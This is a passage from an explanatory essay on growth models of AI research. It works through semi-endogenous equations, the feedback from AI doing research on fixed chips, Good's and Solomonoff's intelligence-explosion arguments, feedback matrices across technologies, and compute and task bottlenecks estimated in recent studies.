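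If the answer depends on the number of lags, a few decades of national data probably aren't enough to decide between the theories. The evidence from single products seems stronger, because it compares effort and progress in the same field and the changes are very large.

### An AI company that doubles its research effort

Suppose an AI company's algorithmic efficiency is doubling every 12 months. The company doubles its research effort once and then holds it constant. With λ at 0.5, the growth rate immediately rises by a factor of 1.41 under both theories, so the doubling time falls to 8.5 months. How the growth rate changes after that depends on β. In the table, A is 1 at the time of the change.

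| | β = 0 (fully endogenous) | β = 0.2 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time after 1 year | 8.5 months | 10 months | 13 months |
| Doubling time after 10 years | 8.5 months | 25 months | 50 months |
| A after 1 year | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| A after 10 years | 18,000 | 227 | 35 |
| A after 10 years at the old effort | 1,024 | 77 | 20 |

After one year, the theories would be hard to tell apart, since all three doubling times fall within the margin of error of Epoch AI's estimate for language models. After ten years, the difference would be obvious. If β is 0, the extra effort has made A almost 18 times higher than it would otherwise have been, and the gap keeps widening. If β is 0.5, A is 1.7 times higher, and the gap will never exceed a factor of 2.

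In the second-generation models, the outcome also depends on what the new researchers work on. If the company puts them all on its existing language model, the first column applies. If it also doubles the number of its products, perhaps adding video and robotics, each product improves no faster than before.

The table assumes the company learns only from its own research. If it does a fifth of the field's research and everyone shares ideas, doubling its effort raises the field's total effort by only 20 percent and the initial growth rate by about 10 percent.

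### Steady progress with growing inputs

AI research effort has been growing quickly. Suppose it rose tenfold while efficiency kept doubling every eight months. With β at 0 and λ at 0.5, the doubling time should have fallen to about two and a half months, so a constant doubling time would count against Romer's version. Semi-endogenous theory would easily explain it, because growing effort would offset growing difficulty. A second-generation model could also explain it, but only if researchers had spread out over about ten times as many products.

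It is less clear how steady progress has been. Estimates of the average doubling time are already imprecise, and separate estimates for the start and end of the period would be more so, so a considerable speed-up could have gone unnoticed. The NanoGPT speedrun, which is close to a single product, even looks a little like β = 0, though there is little evidence for this.

From a steady record, we could also estimate only the ratio r, not β. If r is 1 and both parameters are 0.05 instead of 0.5, doubling the effort would speed up progress by only 3.5 percent at first, and progress would take much longer to fade if effort stopped growing. The theories' predictions differ most when effort stays constant for years, and AI research has not yet had such a period.

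## When AI supplies the research effort

In the models so far, research effort comes from outside the improvement function. People do the research, and their number depends on birth rates, education and budgets, but not on A. AI can change this, because a more efficient AI system can do more research on the same chips.

The simplest model of this feedback assumes that AI does all the research and that the stock of chips is fixed. Neither assumption describes AI companies today, which still employ human researchers and keep buying chips. But together they isolate the question of whether better software could speed up its own improvement without more people or hardware.

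### The equation with feedback

Let K be the amount of compute that runs AI researchers. The number of them that fit on it is proportional to A so, leaving out a constant, research effort is

R = KA

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* puts an expression of this kind into Jones's equation, which gives

dA/dt = δ (KA)^λ A^(1−β) = δ K^λ A^(1+λ−β)

g_A = δ K^λ A^(λ−β)

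The level of A now affects its own growth rate in two ways. A higher A means more AI researchers, which raises the growth rate with elasticity λ. It also means the easier improvements are gone, which lowers the growth rate with elasticity β. With K fixed, the growth rate therefore rises as A grows if λ > β and falls if λ < β.

If λ is smaller than β, r is below 1 and the growth rate falls as A rises, because the extra researchers don't make up for the extra difficulty. If λ equals β, r is 1 and A drops out of the second equation, so A grows exponentially on a fixed stock of chips. If λ is larger than β, r is above 1 and the growth rate keeps rising, so the acceleration is self-sustaining.

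Solving the equation the same way as before gives, whenever λ and β differ,

A^(β−λ) = A0^(β−λ) + (β−λ) δ K^λ t

When β is larger than λ, the right-hand side rises steadily, so A grows as a power of time and has no ceiling. When λ is larger, the right-hand side falls steadily and reaches zero after a time

t* = 1 / ((λ−β) g0)

where g0 is the growth rate at the start. The exponent on A is negative in this case, so the left-hand side can only reach zero if A becomes infinite. This is a finite-time singularity, as in the third toy function.

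An explosion can happen even if research gets harder. Progress accelerates as long as each doubling of efficiency needs less than twice as much research as the one before. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with AI researchers who each write one paper a month and whose number doubles each time their efficiency does. In one version, successive doublings need 2, 6 and 18 papers, so they take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. In the other, they need 2, 3 and 4.5 papers, so they take 2 months, 1.5 months, a little over 1 month, and so on, with infinitely many doublings fitting into eight months.

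The step R = KA relies on some simplifying assumptions. In this equation, A is the efficiency of running a model, which determines how many AI researchers fit on the chips, but most measurements are of training efficiency. Forethought expects the two to improve at roughly similar rates. The equation also assumes that research consists only of thinking. Epoch AI warns that experiments need compute too, and that if better software does little to reduce the amount they need, the model would overstate the case for a singularity.

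### How long the doublings take

Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, each takes about 93 percent as long. If the first doubling takes one year, the tenth takes a little over six months, and the infinite series of doublings takes about 15 years in total.

Halving λ to 0.3 and β to 0.25 leaves r at 1.2, but each doubling now takes almost 97 percent as long as the one before, and the series adds up to about 29 years. With λ at 0.4 and β at 0.5, r is 0.8 and the doublings get longer. The tenth takes about 1.9 years.

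| λ | β | r | Length of tenth doubling | A is 1,000 times higher after | A is a million times higher after | A is infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 1.2 | 0.35 years | 6 years | 8 years | 9 years |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.54 years | 7 years | 11 years | 15 years |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 1.2 | 0.73 years | 9 years | 15 years | 29 years |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 year | 10 years | 20 years | never |
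| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.9 years | 14 years | 42 years | never |

The value of r determines whether growth accelerates, and λ−β determines how fast. Since λ−β equals λ(1 − 1/r), knowing r gives the speed only up to a factor of λ. A record of steady growth reveals r but not λ, so it could show that an explosion would happen while providing little information about when.

Every figure in the table scales with the length of the first doubling. If that doubling takes a month instead of a year, 15 years becomes 15 months. The first doubling could well be much shorter than today's doublings, because full automation would suddenly increase research effort. Training a frontier model takes so much more compute than running one that a company could afterwards use the same chips to run a huge number of copies. Forethought expects this number to reach many millions within a few years, though the first AI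 researchers might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of a human expert's thinking. It assumes that efficiency now doubles about every six months, and guesses that full automation would shorten this to a month or two.

The size of this initial speed-up also depends on λ. Suppose r is 1.2, A doubles once a year before full automation, and automation multiplies research effort by 100. With λ at 0.6, growth immediately becomes about 16 times as fast, and the time in the table falls from 15 years to 11 months. With λ at 0.3, growth becomes only 4 times as fast, and the time falls from 29 years to a little over 7.

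Even if r is below 1, progress could be very fast for a while. In one of Forethought's examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software gets about 30 times better in a bit under a year. Forethought sets λ to 1 here, which makes each doubling 35 percent longer than the last. A lower λ with the same r would make the slowdown gentler. Someone watching the first few doublings would see an enormous jump in the speed of progress whether r was 0.8 or 1.2, and need good measurements to tell whether the doublings were getting longer or shorter.

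### What happens to the long-run growth rate

The semi-endogenous result that A grows at r times the growth rate of effort needs a growth rate of effort that doesn't itself depend on A. With AI doing all the research on fixed chips, effort grows exactly as fast as A, so the condition for balanced growth becomes

g_A = r g_A

If r is not 1, only zero growth satisfies this equation. The balanced path that used to attract all other paths is gone.

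If r is below 1, growth can still continue as long as the stock of chips grows. Effort then grows at the rate of K plus the rate of A, and solving for the balanced path gives

g_A = r g_K / (1−r)

With r at 0.8 and compute growing by 20 percent a year, efficiency grows by 80 percent a year when AI does the research. If human researchers did the work and their number grew by 20 percent a year, efficiency would grow by only 16 percent a year. The feedback multiplies the effect of growing inputs by 1/(1−r), which is 5 here and grows without limit as r approaches 1.

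Jones could treat population growth as given, but the growth of compute depends on investment, taxes, building permits and export controls. So a government that permanently changed how fast the stock of chips grew would permanently change the growth rate of A. For r below 1, a single increase in the stock still raises only the level of A, not its long-run growth rate. With r at 0.8, doubling the chips eventually makes A 16 times as high, compared with 1.7 times for doubling the number of human researchers. The full effect takes a very long time. In the example where λ is 0.4, A is between five and six times as high after 20 years as it would have been without the extra chips.

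When r = 1, the size of the chip stock determines the growth rate, as the number of researchers does in Romer's model. When r is above 1, it affects how soon the singularity arrives. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, doubling the chips makes initial growth 1.5 times as fast and shortens the time to the singularity from 15 years to 10.

An r of exactly 1 would normally be an unlikely coincidence. Forethought suggests that people might produce something like it by putting up barriers when progress feels too fast and removing them when it feels too slow, much as governments tightened and relaxed restrictions during the COVID pandemic. This political response would make growth roughly exponential, whatever the underlying parameters.

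### Good's argument

The idea of an intelligence explosion is much older than these equations. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the mathematician Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better ones. He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that would leave human intelligence far behind.

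His premises establish that machines can take over the research and keep finding improvements. In the model, this means that R depends on A and that dA/dt stays above zero, which is true for any value of β. The premises don't specify how much harder each improvement is than the last, so they don't establish whether growth speeds up. With λ at 0.4 and β at 0.5, every generation of machines designs a better one, but each doubling of A takes longer than the one before.

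Given his premises, Good's word "unquestionably" is justified for his conclusion that people would be left far behind, but not for the explosion. Even with r at 0.8, A rises without limit, and in the example above it is a thousand times higher after 14 years. If efficiency translates into intelligence at all well, people would be left far behind with or without an explosion.

A defender of Good could reply that the model counts only the number of AI researchers, whereas better machines would also be cleverer and might find things that many ordinary researchers would miss. The model can include this by letting research effort rise faster than efficiency A, as A to the power m, with m above 1. The threshold is then mr = 1, so an r of 0.8 would be enough if m were above 1.25. This change makes an explosion more likely, but not certain, because the outcome now also depends on m, which would have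 to be measured.

### Solomonoff's equations

The computer scientist Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, turned the idea into mathematics. He imagined adding artificial computer scientists to the human ones. Let N be the size of the whole community, with N = 1 for the humans alone, let X be the computing power that a dollar buys, and let s be the yearly spending on artificial scientists. In these symbols, his equations are

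dN/dt = sX

dX/dt = aNX

As computing gets cheaper, the same money buys more AI scientists, and more scientists make the price of computing fall faster. The parameter a was chosen so that a community of constant size would double X every four years, which was roughly the trend at the time.

N then becomes infinite in finite time for any positive level of spending. At s = 1, which is enough to buy the equivalent of the human research community in a year at initial prices, this takes 4.6 years. At a tenth of that spending it takes 11 years, and at a hundredth it takes 21.5 years. Cutting the budget by 99 percent makes the time to the singularity less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from the feedback.

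Solomonoff's second equation is an improvement function with λ at 1 and β at 0, the same form that Romer used five years later. Setting β to 0 guarantees the singularity, because feedback then always outweighs diminishing returns. Solomonoff inferred this assumption from the steady fall in the cost of computing, and he admitted that expecting the fall to continue required faith in technologies nobody had discovered yet.

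Using Jones's β of 0.2 for chips instead matters less than one might expect, because r is still 5. Solomonoff's equations produce a singularity for any β below 1, though it comes later. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down as the date approaches, but he thought it very likely that the artificial community would grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years.

### Ideas, output and machines

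Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a paper that first circulated in 2017, brought the question into modern growth theory. In their model of fully automated research, machines do all the work, and the economy buys them out of its savings. With λ at 1, the improvement function is

dA/dt = K A^(1−β)

where K is now the stock of machines. Better ideas raise output, some of the output becomes new machines, and the machines produce more ideas. So the feedback runs through the economy's investment, whereas in the software model it runs on a fixed stock of chips.

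They prove that A becomes infinite in finite time if β is below 1. If we ignore wear and choose convenient units, the product of the growth rates of A and K is A^(1−β). A eventually grows faster than K, so its growth rate must then exceed the square root of this product, A^((1−β)/2). When β is below 1, this lower bound rises as a positive power of A, which is enough to make A infinite in finite time. Since λ is 1, β is below 1 exactly when r is above 1.

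Aghion and colleagues distinguish two kinds of explosion. In Type I, the growth rate rises without bound but is finite at every date. In Type II, output becomes infinite at a finite date. Automating all production of goods while ideas keep improving at a steady rate gives Type I, because output is then proportional to the stock of machines and each machine keeps getting more productive. The software model with r above 1 always gives Type II. Growth rates rise in both types, so evidence of rising growth rates would not by itself show that the path is a hyperbola.

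These results also depend heavily on full automation. If human and machine tasks are hard to substitute for one another, and companies automate a fixed share of the remaining research tasks every year, growth becomes faster but stays exponential in the long run.

Aghion and colleagues consider several objections, but only the one about the search for ideas bears directly on r. They give two reasons why β may be high. The first is that human researchers have more to learn before they reach the frontier than their predecessors did. An AI system that can absorb far more knowledge may not have this problem. The second is that there may be fewer good ideas left, in which case a better researcher faces the same shortage.

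A β estimated from human research could therefore be too high for AI research, by an amount that depends on how much of the difficulty comes from training people. λ could also change, in either direction. Solomonoff suggested in an afterthought that the parts of one large machine would communicate so much better than human colleagues that doubling its capacity would more than double its scientific output, which would put λ above 1. But Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that copies of one model share the same biases, so a hundred of them may contribute less than a more varied team. He also argues that only a limited number of researchers can usefully work at any given time, in which case r above 1 would not guarantee an explosion.

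### Several technologies at once

AI could improve other technologies besides software. Better chips also allow more AI researchers to run, and a richer economy can buy more chips. Even if software can't sustain acceleration alone, all of these together might.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, build a semi-endogenous model of a network of technologies. Each technology has its own diminishing returns, but progress in one can make research on the others more productive. Higher output also funds more research. They derive a condition under which the combined feedback overcomes diminishing returns and growth becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential.

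The condition uses a feedback matrix, a table with one row and one column for each technology. Each entry measures a level effect, the number of times the row technology eventually doubles if the column technology doubles once and everything else stays the same. It equals the row technology's r multiplied by the elasticity of its research effort with respect to the column technology. With a single technology and R = KA, the only entry is r.

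Each application of the matrix gives the next round of an improvement's effects across the network. The dominant eigenvalue is the factor by which these effects are eventually multiplied each round. If it is below 1, the effects shrink and their total is finite, but if it is above 1, the effects grow and so does the growth rate. This extends the threshold r = 1 to any number of technologies.

Suppose software has an r of 0.8 and AI does all the research on it (both figures are invented). Chips, measured by the computing power a dollar buys, have an r of 5, in line with Jones's estimate, but AI does only 5 percent of the research on them. The yearly budget for chips is fixed, so the amount of AI labour is proportional to software efficiency times chip efficiency.

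Doubling either technology doubles AI labour. In software research, this doubles the effort, which eventually yields 0.8 doublings of software. In chip research, on the simplest assumption about mixed teams of people and AI, it raises effort by only 0.05 doublings. Each doubling of effort yields 5 doublings of chip efficiency, so chip efficiency rises by 0.25 doublings.

| Eventual doublings of | After one doubling of software | After one doubling of chips |
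|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Chips | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Both columns are the same because doubling either technology has the same effect on AI labour. When the columns are identical, the dominant eigenvalue is the sum of either one, here 1.05, so growth is explosive.

To see why, suppose the company permanently doubles its budget for chips. AI labour doubles, and this eventually leads to 0.8 doublings of software and 0.25 of chips. Together they add another 1.05 doublings of AI labour, which lead to 1.10 more, then 1.16, and so on without end. If AI did no chip research, the rounds would be 0.8, 0.64, 0.51 and so on, adding up to four doublings, which is the 16-fold level effect from the earlier example with r at 0.8.

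Automating a small share of chip research can have a disproportionately large effect because the return to that research has been so high. But the gains take longer to arrive than those from new software, which can run on all of a company's chips within days. A better chip design does nothing until a factory has made the chips and someone has installed them.

The same mathematics also applies to companies. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) defines a reproduction number for AI research as the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which progress gets harder. With constant elasticities and R = KA, this number is λ/β, so the paper's threshold of 1 is again r = 1. Burtsev then lets laboratories learn from one another. Suppose two similar laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work, and learning from the other adds 0.4. The dominant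 eigenvalue is 1.1, so the pair accelerates although neither would alone. A company that measured only how much its own models sped up its own research could miss this.

### When output pays for research

The fixed budget for chips is the last input set outside the model. In a growing economy, companies can spend more on chips every year, and if AI contributes to that growth, the matrix needs another feedback loop.

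The stock of chips can be treated like a technology with an r of 1, because permanently doubling spending on chips eventually doubles the stock. If spending is a constant share of output, the new row in the matrix depends on how much AI labour raises output. Suppose AI does 5 percent of the work in producing ordinary goods and services, and labour accounts for 60 percent of output. Doubling AI labour then raises output by about 0.03 doublings, and the dominant eigenvalue rises from 1.05 to 1.08.

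That addition is small compared with the 0.25 that the same 5 percent of automation contributed in chip research. Davidson and colleagues find a similar imbalance in their calibrated model. In a column on the paper, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, they report that automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring about explosive growth as automating one in final goods production.

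The economic loop becomes much stronger as AI takes over more of ordinary production. In a review of the economics of full automation, Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production alone would dramatically raise the growth rate, since machines could build more machines. Automating research would speed up this transformation but might not cause it alone. Aghion and colleagues similarly argue that if physical tasks remain essential to production, an intelligence explosion in cognitive work would make output explode only if the superintelligence also found ways to improve those physical tasks rapidly.

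Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough probabilities that each loop could sustain accelerating progress: about 50 percent for the software loop alone, 65 percent for the loop through chip technology, and 80 percent for the loop through chip production. These are judgments, not estimates from a fitted model, but the ranking fits the theory, because software has to overcome its own diminishing returns without help, while a factory run by machines can grow by copying what already works.

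Davidson and colleagues calibrate their model using the share of output that goes to labour, the returns to research in each technology, and the share of tasks that AI performs in each sector. If AI does the same share everywhere, the threshold for explosive growth is only 13 percent of tasks. The invented example gives a similar answer. Its three returns are 0.8, 5 and 0.6 (the labour share times an r of 1), which add up to 6.4, so AI would have to do 1/6.4, or about 16 percent, of the work. Most of that total comes from chips, so the threshold would be far higher if the high return to chip research didn't last.

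Automation would also raise growth substantially before the threshold. In the calibrated model, automating 8 percent of tasks is enough to double the economy's balanced growth rate, because the multiplier rises steeply as the feedback approaches 1.

In the best-known simulation by Davidson and colleagues, AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in every other sector, and the model reaches a singularity within six years. They calibrated it to recent trends in AI progress. According to the column, the stock of AI compute has doubled every seven months since 2022, and the compute needed to reach a given performance falls by about two-thirds a year. The date of the singularity depends heavily on these starting speeds, as it does on g0 in the model with one technology. Davidson and colleagues note that the explosion can take many decades when the feedback is only just strong enough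 to produce it, so being over the threshold does not imply a singularity within six years.

They call the six-year calculation illustrative, and it leaves out bottlenecks. Both the calculation and the 13 percent threshold assume that plentiful AI labour can replace scarce human labour at a constant rate. If some essential tasks need people, adding more AI workers helps less and less, and growth slows. Davidson and colleagues find that explosive growth is still possible in that case if AI keeps taking over new tasks quickly enough.

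## What research effort is made of

The equation R = KA leaves out experiments. To find out whether a new training method works, a team has to train models with and without it, which takes chips. A company with a hundred times as many researchers and the same chips for experiments could test only a few of the extra ideas. How much its research effort would rise depends on how well thinking can substitute for testing.

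### Combining labour and experiments

The usual approach splits effort into cognitive labour, L, and experimental compute, E. People and AI both supply labour, and if an AI researcher can do everything a human one can, their numbers simply add up:

L = H + KA

Here H is the number of human researchers and KA, as before, the number of AI researchers. A constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function then combines labour and experiments:

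R = [γ E^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight γ reflects the importance of experiments, and the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. If compute becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to wages, a company that wants the same effort at the lowest cost will use about σ percent more compute per researcher. Economists call the inputs substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. If σ is 0, research needs the inputs in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers, and adding more of only one doesn't help. If σ is 1, the formula becomes R = E^γ L^(1−γ), known as the Cobb–Douglas function.

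Suppose that AI does all the labour, the two weights are equal, and E, L and R all start at 1. AI labour then rises a hundredfold while experimental compute stays the same. With σ at 0.5, the exponents inside the brackets are −1, so

R = 1 / (0.5/E + 0.5/L) = 1 / (0.5 + 0.005) ≈ 1.98

Effort doesn't even double, and with infinite labour it would exactly double. With σ at 2, the exponents are 0.5, so

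R = (0.5 √E + 0.5 √L)² = (0.5 + 5)² ≈ 30

| AI labour | R (σ = 0.5) | Elasticity of R to labour | R (σ = 1) | Elasticity | R (σ = 2) | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 0.09 | 3.2 | 0.5 | 4.3 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.5 | 30 | 0.91 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 0.0001 | 100 | 0.5 | 2,550 | 0.99 |

At the start, 1 percent more labour raises effort by 0.5 percent in all three cases. After the hundredfold increase, another 1 percent raises it by 0.01 percent if σ is 0.5 and by 0.91 percent if σ is 2.

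Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this function into Jones's equation and work out when growth explodes on a fixed stock of chips. If σ is above 1, AI labour eventually accounts for nearly all research effort, and growth explodes under the familiar condition that r is above 1. If σ is exactly 1, effort rises only with A^(1−γ), so r has to exceed 1/(1−γ), which is 2 with equal weights. If σ is below 1, effort has a ceiling, and growth explodes only if β is negative. With a negative β, a constant number of human researchers could cause an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

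### What four AI companies chose

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how companies responded as compute became cheaper relative to wages. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each, they estimated the number of employees, the average wage, the rental price of chips and the amount of research compute.

Their first version uses the CES function above and gives a σ of 2.58, so labour and compute are strong substitutes. The standard error is 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for doubts about the data. The second version replaces research compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, on the assumption that bigger models need bigger experiments. This gives a σ of −0.10, with standard errors of 0.18 and 0.42. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but zero is well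 within the margin of error, and a σ near zero would make labour and experiments almost perfect complements.

An invented example shows how the same history can produce both answers. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a company responds by using a hundred times as much research compute per employee. The ratio of compute to employees has risen by the square of the price change, so σ is 2. Now suppose the company's largest models have also grown, so that each near-frontier experiment needs a hundred times as much compute. The company can run only as many of these experiments per employee as before, and each costs ten times as much relative to wages. The ratio of experiments to employees hasn't changed despite the tenfold rise in their relative price, so σ is 0.

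Whitfill and Wu see merit in both versions. The first has better data, but if it were right, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the estimate, which instead fell to about zero. This test is weaker than it looks, because they had no separate data on research compute. They took a ratio from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied it to every company and year. Once the regression controls for training compute, the only variation left for prices to explain is in the number of employees. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong, because it effectively assumes that the number of frontier experiments never changed.

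The first estimate isn't very stable either. σ is 1.49 (standard error 0.67) with data from 2020 onwards, and 0.89 (standard error 0.10) with a different way of calculating the price of compute. Whitfill and Wu call their alternative results qualitatively similar, but a σ of 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold that matters for an explosion.

The compute estimates also look too low. They come from published models and imply that OpenAI's research compute in 2024 cost roughly $30 million, when the company reportedly spent about $1 billion. This wouldn't bias σ if the estimates were off by the same proportion every year, but it would if the error changed along with prices. The method also assumes that companies can hire as many people as they want at the going wage. If they buy chips because they can't recruit fast enough, the shortage of people will look like substitution in the data.

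Even a perfect estimate from these companies would describe only human teams. A company can hire more people, but not people who think a hundred times as fast. If AI researchers could use that speed to choose and design experiments much better, they might need fewer experiments, and σ for AI labour would be higher than any value in the historical record.

### When software makes experiments cheaper

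The ceiling on effort at σ below 1 assumes that better software doesn't reduce the compute an experiment needs. But a more efficient training algorithm can reduce it, just as efficiency reduces the compute an AI researcher needs. If both compute requirements are inversely proportional to A, then A multiplies both inputs. Doubling both inputs of a CES function doubles its output, so effort is again proportional to A for any σ. The condition for an explosion is then r above 1, even if the inputs are perfect complements.

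In an intermediate case, the compute needed per experiment might fall more slowly than the compute needed for the same amount of thinking. Suppose the number of experiments that fit on the chips rises as A^ε, with ε between 0 and 1. With σ below 1, the slower input eventually determines how fast effort grows, so the condition becomes εr > 1. If ε is 0.5, for example, r has to be above 2.

Some critics of the CES approach would drop it in favour of a Jones-style equation, in which each input has its own constant exponent:

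dA/dt = δ E^a L^b A^(1−β)

They argue that a CES function describes how inputs combine at one moment, while an explosion depends on whether accumulated ideas keep making the same chips more productive. In this version, growth accelerates if b + εa is above β. Suppose a and b are 0.3 and β is 0.5. If software does nothing for experiments (ε = 0), the sum is 0.3 and growth slows. If software helps experiments as much as it helps thinking (ε = 1), the sum is 0.6 and growth accelerates.

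The CES function can accommodate the point about accumulated ideas, which is a good one. Whitfill and Wu already use theirs inside Jones's equation, and adding A to experimental compute is a small change. The Jones-style form multiplies the inputs, which amounts to setting σ to 1. This rules out a ceiling on progress from a fixed number of experiments, but whether such a ceiling exists is what the two sides disagree about.

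The value of ε probably depends on the experiment. Training a small model to a fixed level of performance takes less compute as algorithms improve. But if a test has to run at close to the scale of the newest model, and the company uses its efficiency gains to make that model better instead of smaller, the test takes as much compute as before. A company could avoid this for a while by keeping its models at the same level of capability and using the compute it saves to run more AI researchers.

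### Tasks that AI can't do yet

In the sum L = H + KA, every AI researcher counts as a full replacement for a person. Tadepalli objects that if labour is a single quantity, enough first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. By the same reasoning, enough copies of a weak AI model could replace a much better one.

In Tadepalli's alternative, research consists of many tasks. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much AI produces per unit of compute on the tasks it can do. People and AI are perfect substitutes within a task both can do, but the tasks are complements, so σ is below 1.

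This creates two ceilings on research effort. Even if AI labour were unlimited, people would still have to do the remaining tasks. If α is the share that AI can do and all H human researchers concentrate on the rest, effort can't exceed

H / (1−α)^(1/(1−σ))

Efficiency does not affect this ceiling. With Tadepalli's baseline σ of 0.61, it is about 6 times the human team's own effort when AI can do half the tasks, and about 370 times when it can do 90 percent.

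The other limit on research effort is the total supply of labour. If the chips run AI researchers equivalent to ten human teams, and there is one human team, effort can't exceed 11 teams even if AI can do every task. More capability only spreads the same AI labour over more tasks.

Efficiency alone therefore can't sustain acceleration, because as AI labour becomes abundant, progress depends more and more on the tasks that only people can do (the Baumol effect). Capability alone can't sustain it either, because it leaves the company with a fixed population of AI researchers who face ever harder problems. In a semi-endogenous model, a fixed population can't sustain even exponential growth.

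The growth rate keeps rising only if both ceilings rise fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty. Suppose a 1 percent improvement in the underlying technology raises efficiency by η percent and shrinks the share of human-only tasks by μ percent. The two conditions are

efficiency return = λη/β > 1

capability return = λμ / ((1−σ)β) > 1

The efficiency return is the number of times AI labour doubles when cumulative research doubles, and the capability return is the number of times the ceiling imposed by human-only tasks doubles. The efficiency condition is the threshold r = 1 from the simpler model. The capability condition is new and doesn't require full automation. AI never learns to do every task in this model, but growth can still explode if the human share shrinks fast enough.

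Tadepalli estimates both returns from past growth rates. The efficiency return is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of staff at AI laboratories. For the capability return, he uses the length of tasks that AI can complete to infer how fast the human-only share is shrinking. He draws all the inputs 200,000 times from ranges meant to cover the published evidence.

| | Baseline | Median draw | 95% interval | Draws above 1 |
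|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability return | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

Both conditions hold in 49 percent of draws, and acceleration is self-sustaining in those draws. Only the capability condition holds in 37 percent, only the efficiency condition in 7 percent, and neither in the remaining 7 percent. Tadepalli cautions that 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the chosen ranges. The finding that efficiency usually has the lower return (in 80 percent of draws) is more robust.

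The value of σ matters little because strong bottlenecks are less of an obstacle when the tasks that cause them are disappearing quickly. If σ were 0 and everything else stayed at the baseline, the capability return would be about 1.35, still above 1. Learning σ exactly would remove only 2 percent of the uncertainty about whether growth explodes, while learning the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent.

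These results depend on the strong assumptions that the elasticities η and μ are constant at every level of technology, that AI can do all tasks up to a certain length and none beyond it, and that the distribution of long tasks follows a power law. Better work within a task is also assumed to count the same as cheaper work, so an AI with much better judgement than any human about which research to pursue would count only as more efficient. The growth rates also come from different periods.

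Tadepalli's most important omission is experimental compute, which is left out entirely. If experiments are essential and no amount of labour can replace them, the model would need a third condition, presumably that experiments also become cheaper fast enough. Adding this condition could only reduce the share of draws in which growth explodes.

### How much unlimited AI would speed up research

Bottlenecks also limit how much a sudden improvement in AI can speed up research before any feedback begins. Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones of the growth equation) calculates this limit for a laboratory with a fixed budget in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). In his model, the elasticity of progress with respect to machine quality equals machines' share of research spending. As machines improve, the laboratory needs to spend less on them and more on everything else,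 so their share falls and further improvements matter less.

About a third of research spending goes on things other than labour. If σ is 0.5 and machines become infinitely good at everything they already do, progress speeds up only 2.25-fold. A factor of 1.5 comes from the machines' tasks no longer being a constraint, and another factor of 1.5 comes from moving the money saved to the remaining tasks. If AI can do only half of the non-labour tasks, because the rest need things like telescopes and buildings, progress speeds up 1.44-fold.

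Automating human tasks makes a much bigger difference. With perfect machines, progress could be up to 4 times as fast if AI automated a quarter of the tasks that people do now, and up to 225 times as fast if it automated 90 percent. To speed up progress tenfold, AI would have to take over roughly half of those tasks, however good it was at the others.

Benjamin Jones bases the σ of 0.5 partly on an earlier study with Ahmadpoor of hundreds of scientific and technological fields, but that study compared people within teams, not people with machines. He also points out that a computer can invert in a minute a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't advanced nearly that fast. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, explains that people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. The example is good evidence that calculation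 alone wasn't the bottleneck, but weaker evidence about AI, which might also learn to choose the hypothesis.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply similar reasoning to the whole economy, with a σ of 0.3. Infinite productivity in tasks that account for a third of spending would raise output by less than 20 percent if nothing else changed. In their full model, though, the economy spends part of its output on research, the resulting ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research.

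In this model, better machines lower machines' share of income because they make their own tasks cheap, while automation raises it by giving machines more tasks. In the baseline case these effects nearly cancel out, so the share stays at about 37 percent while growth accelerates.

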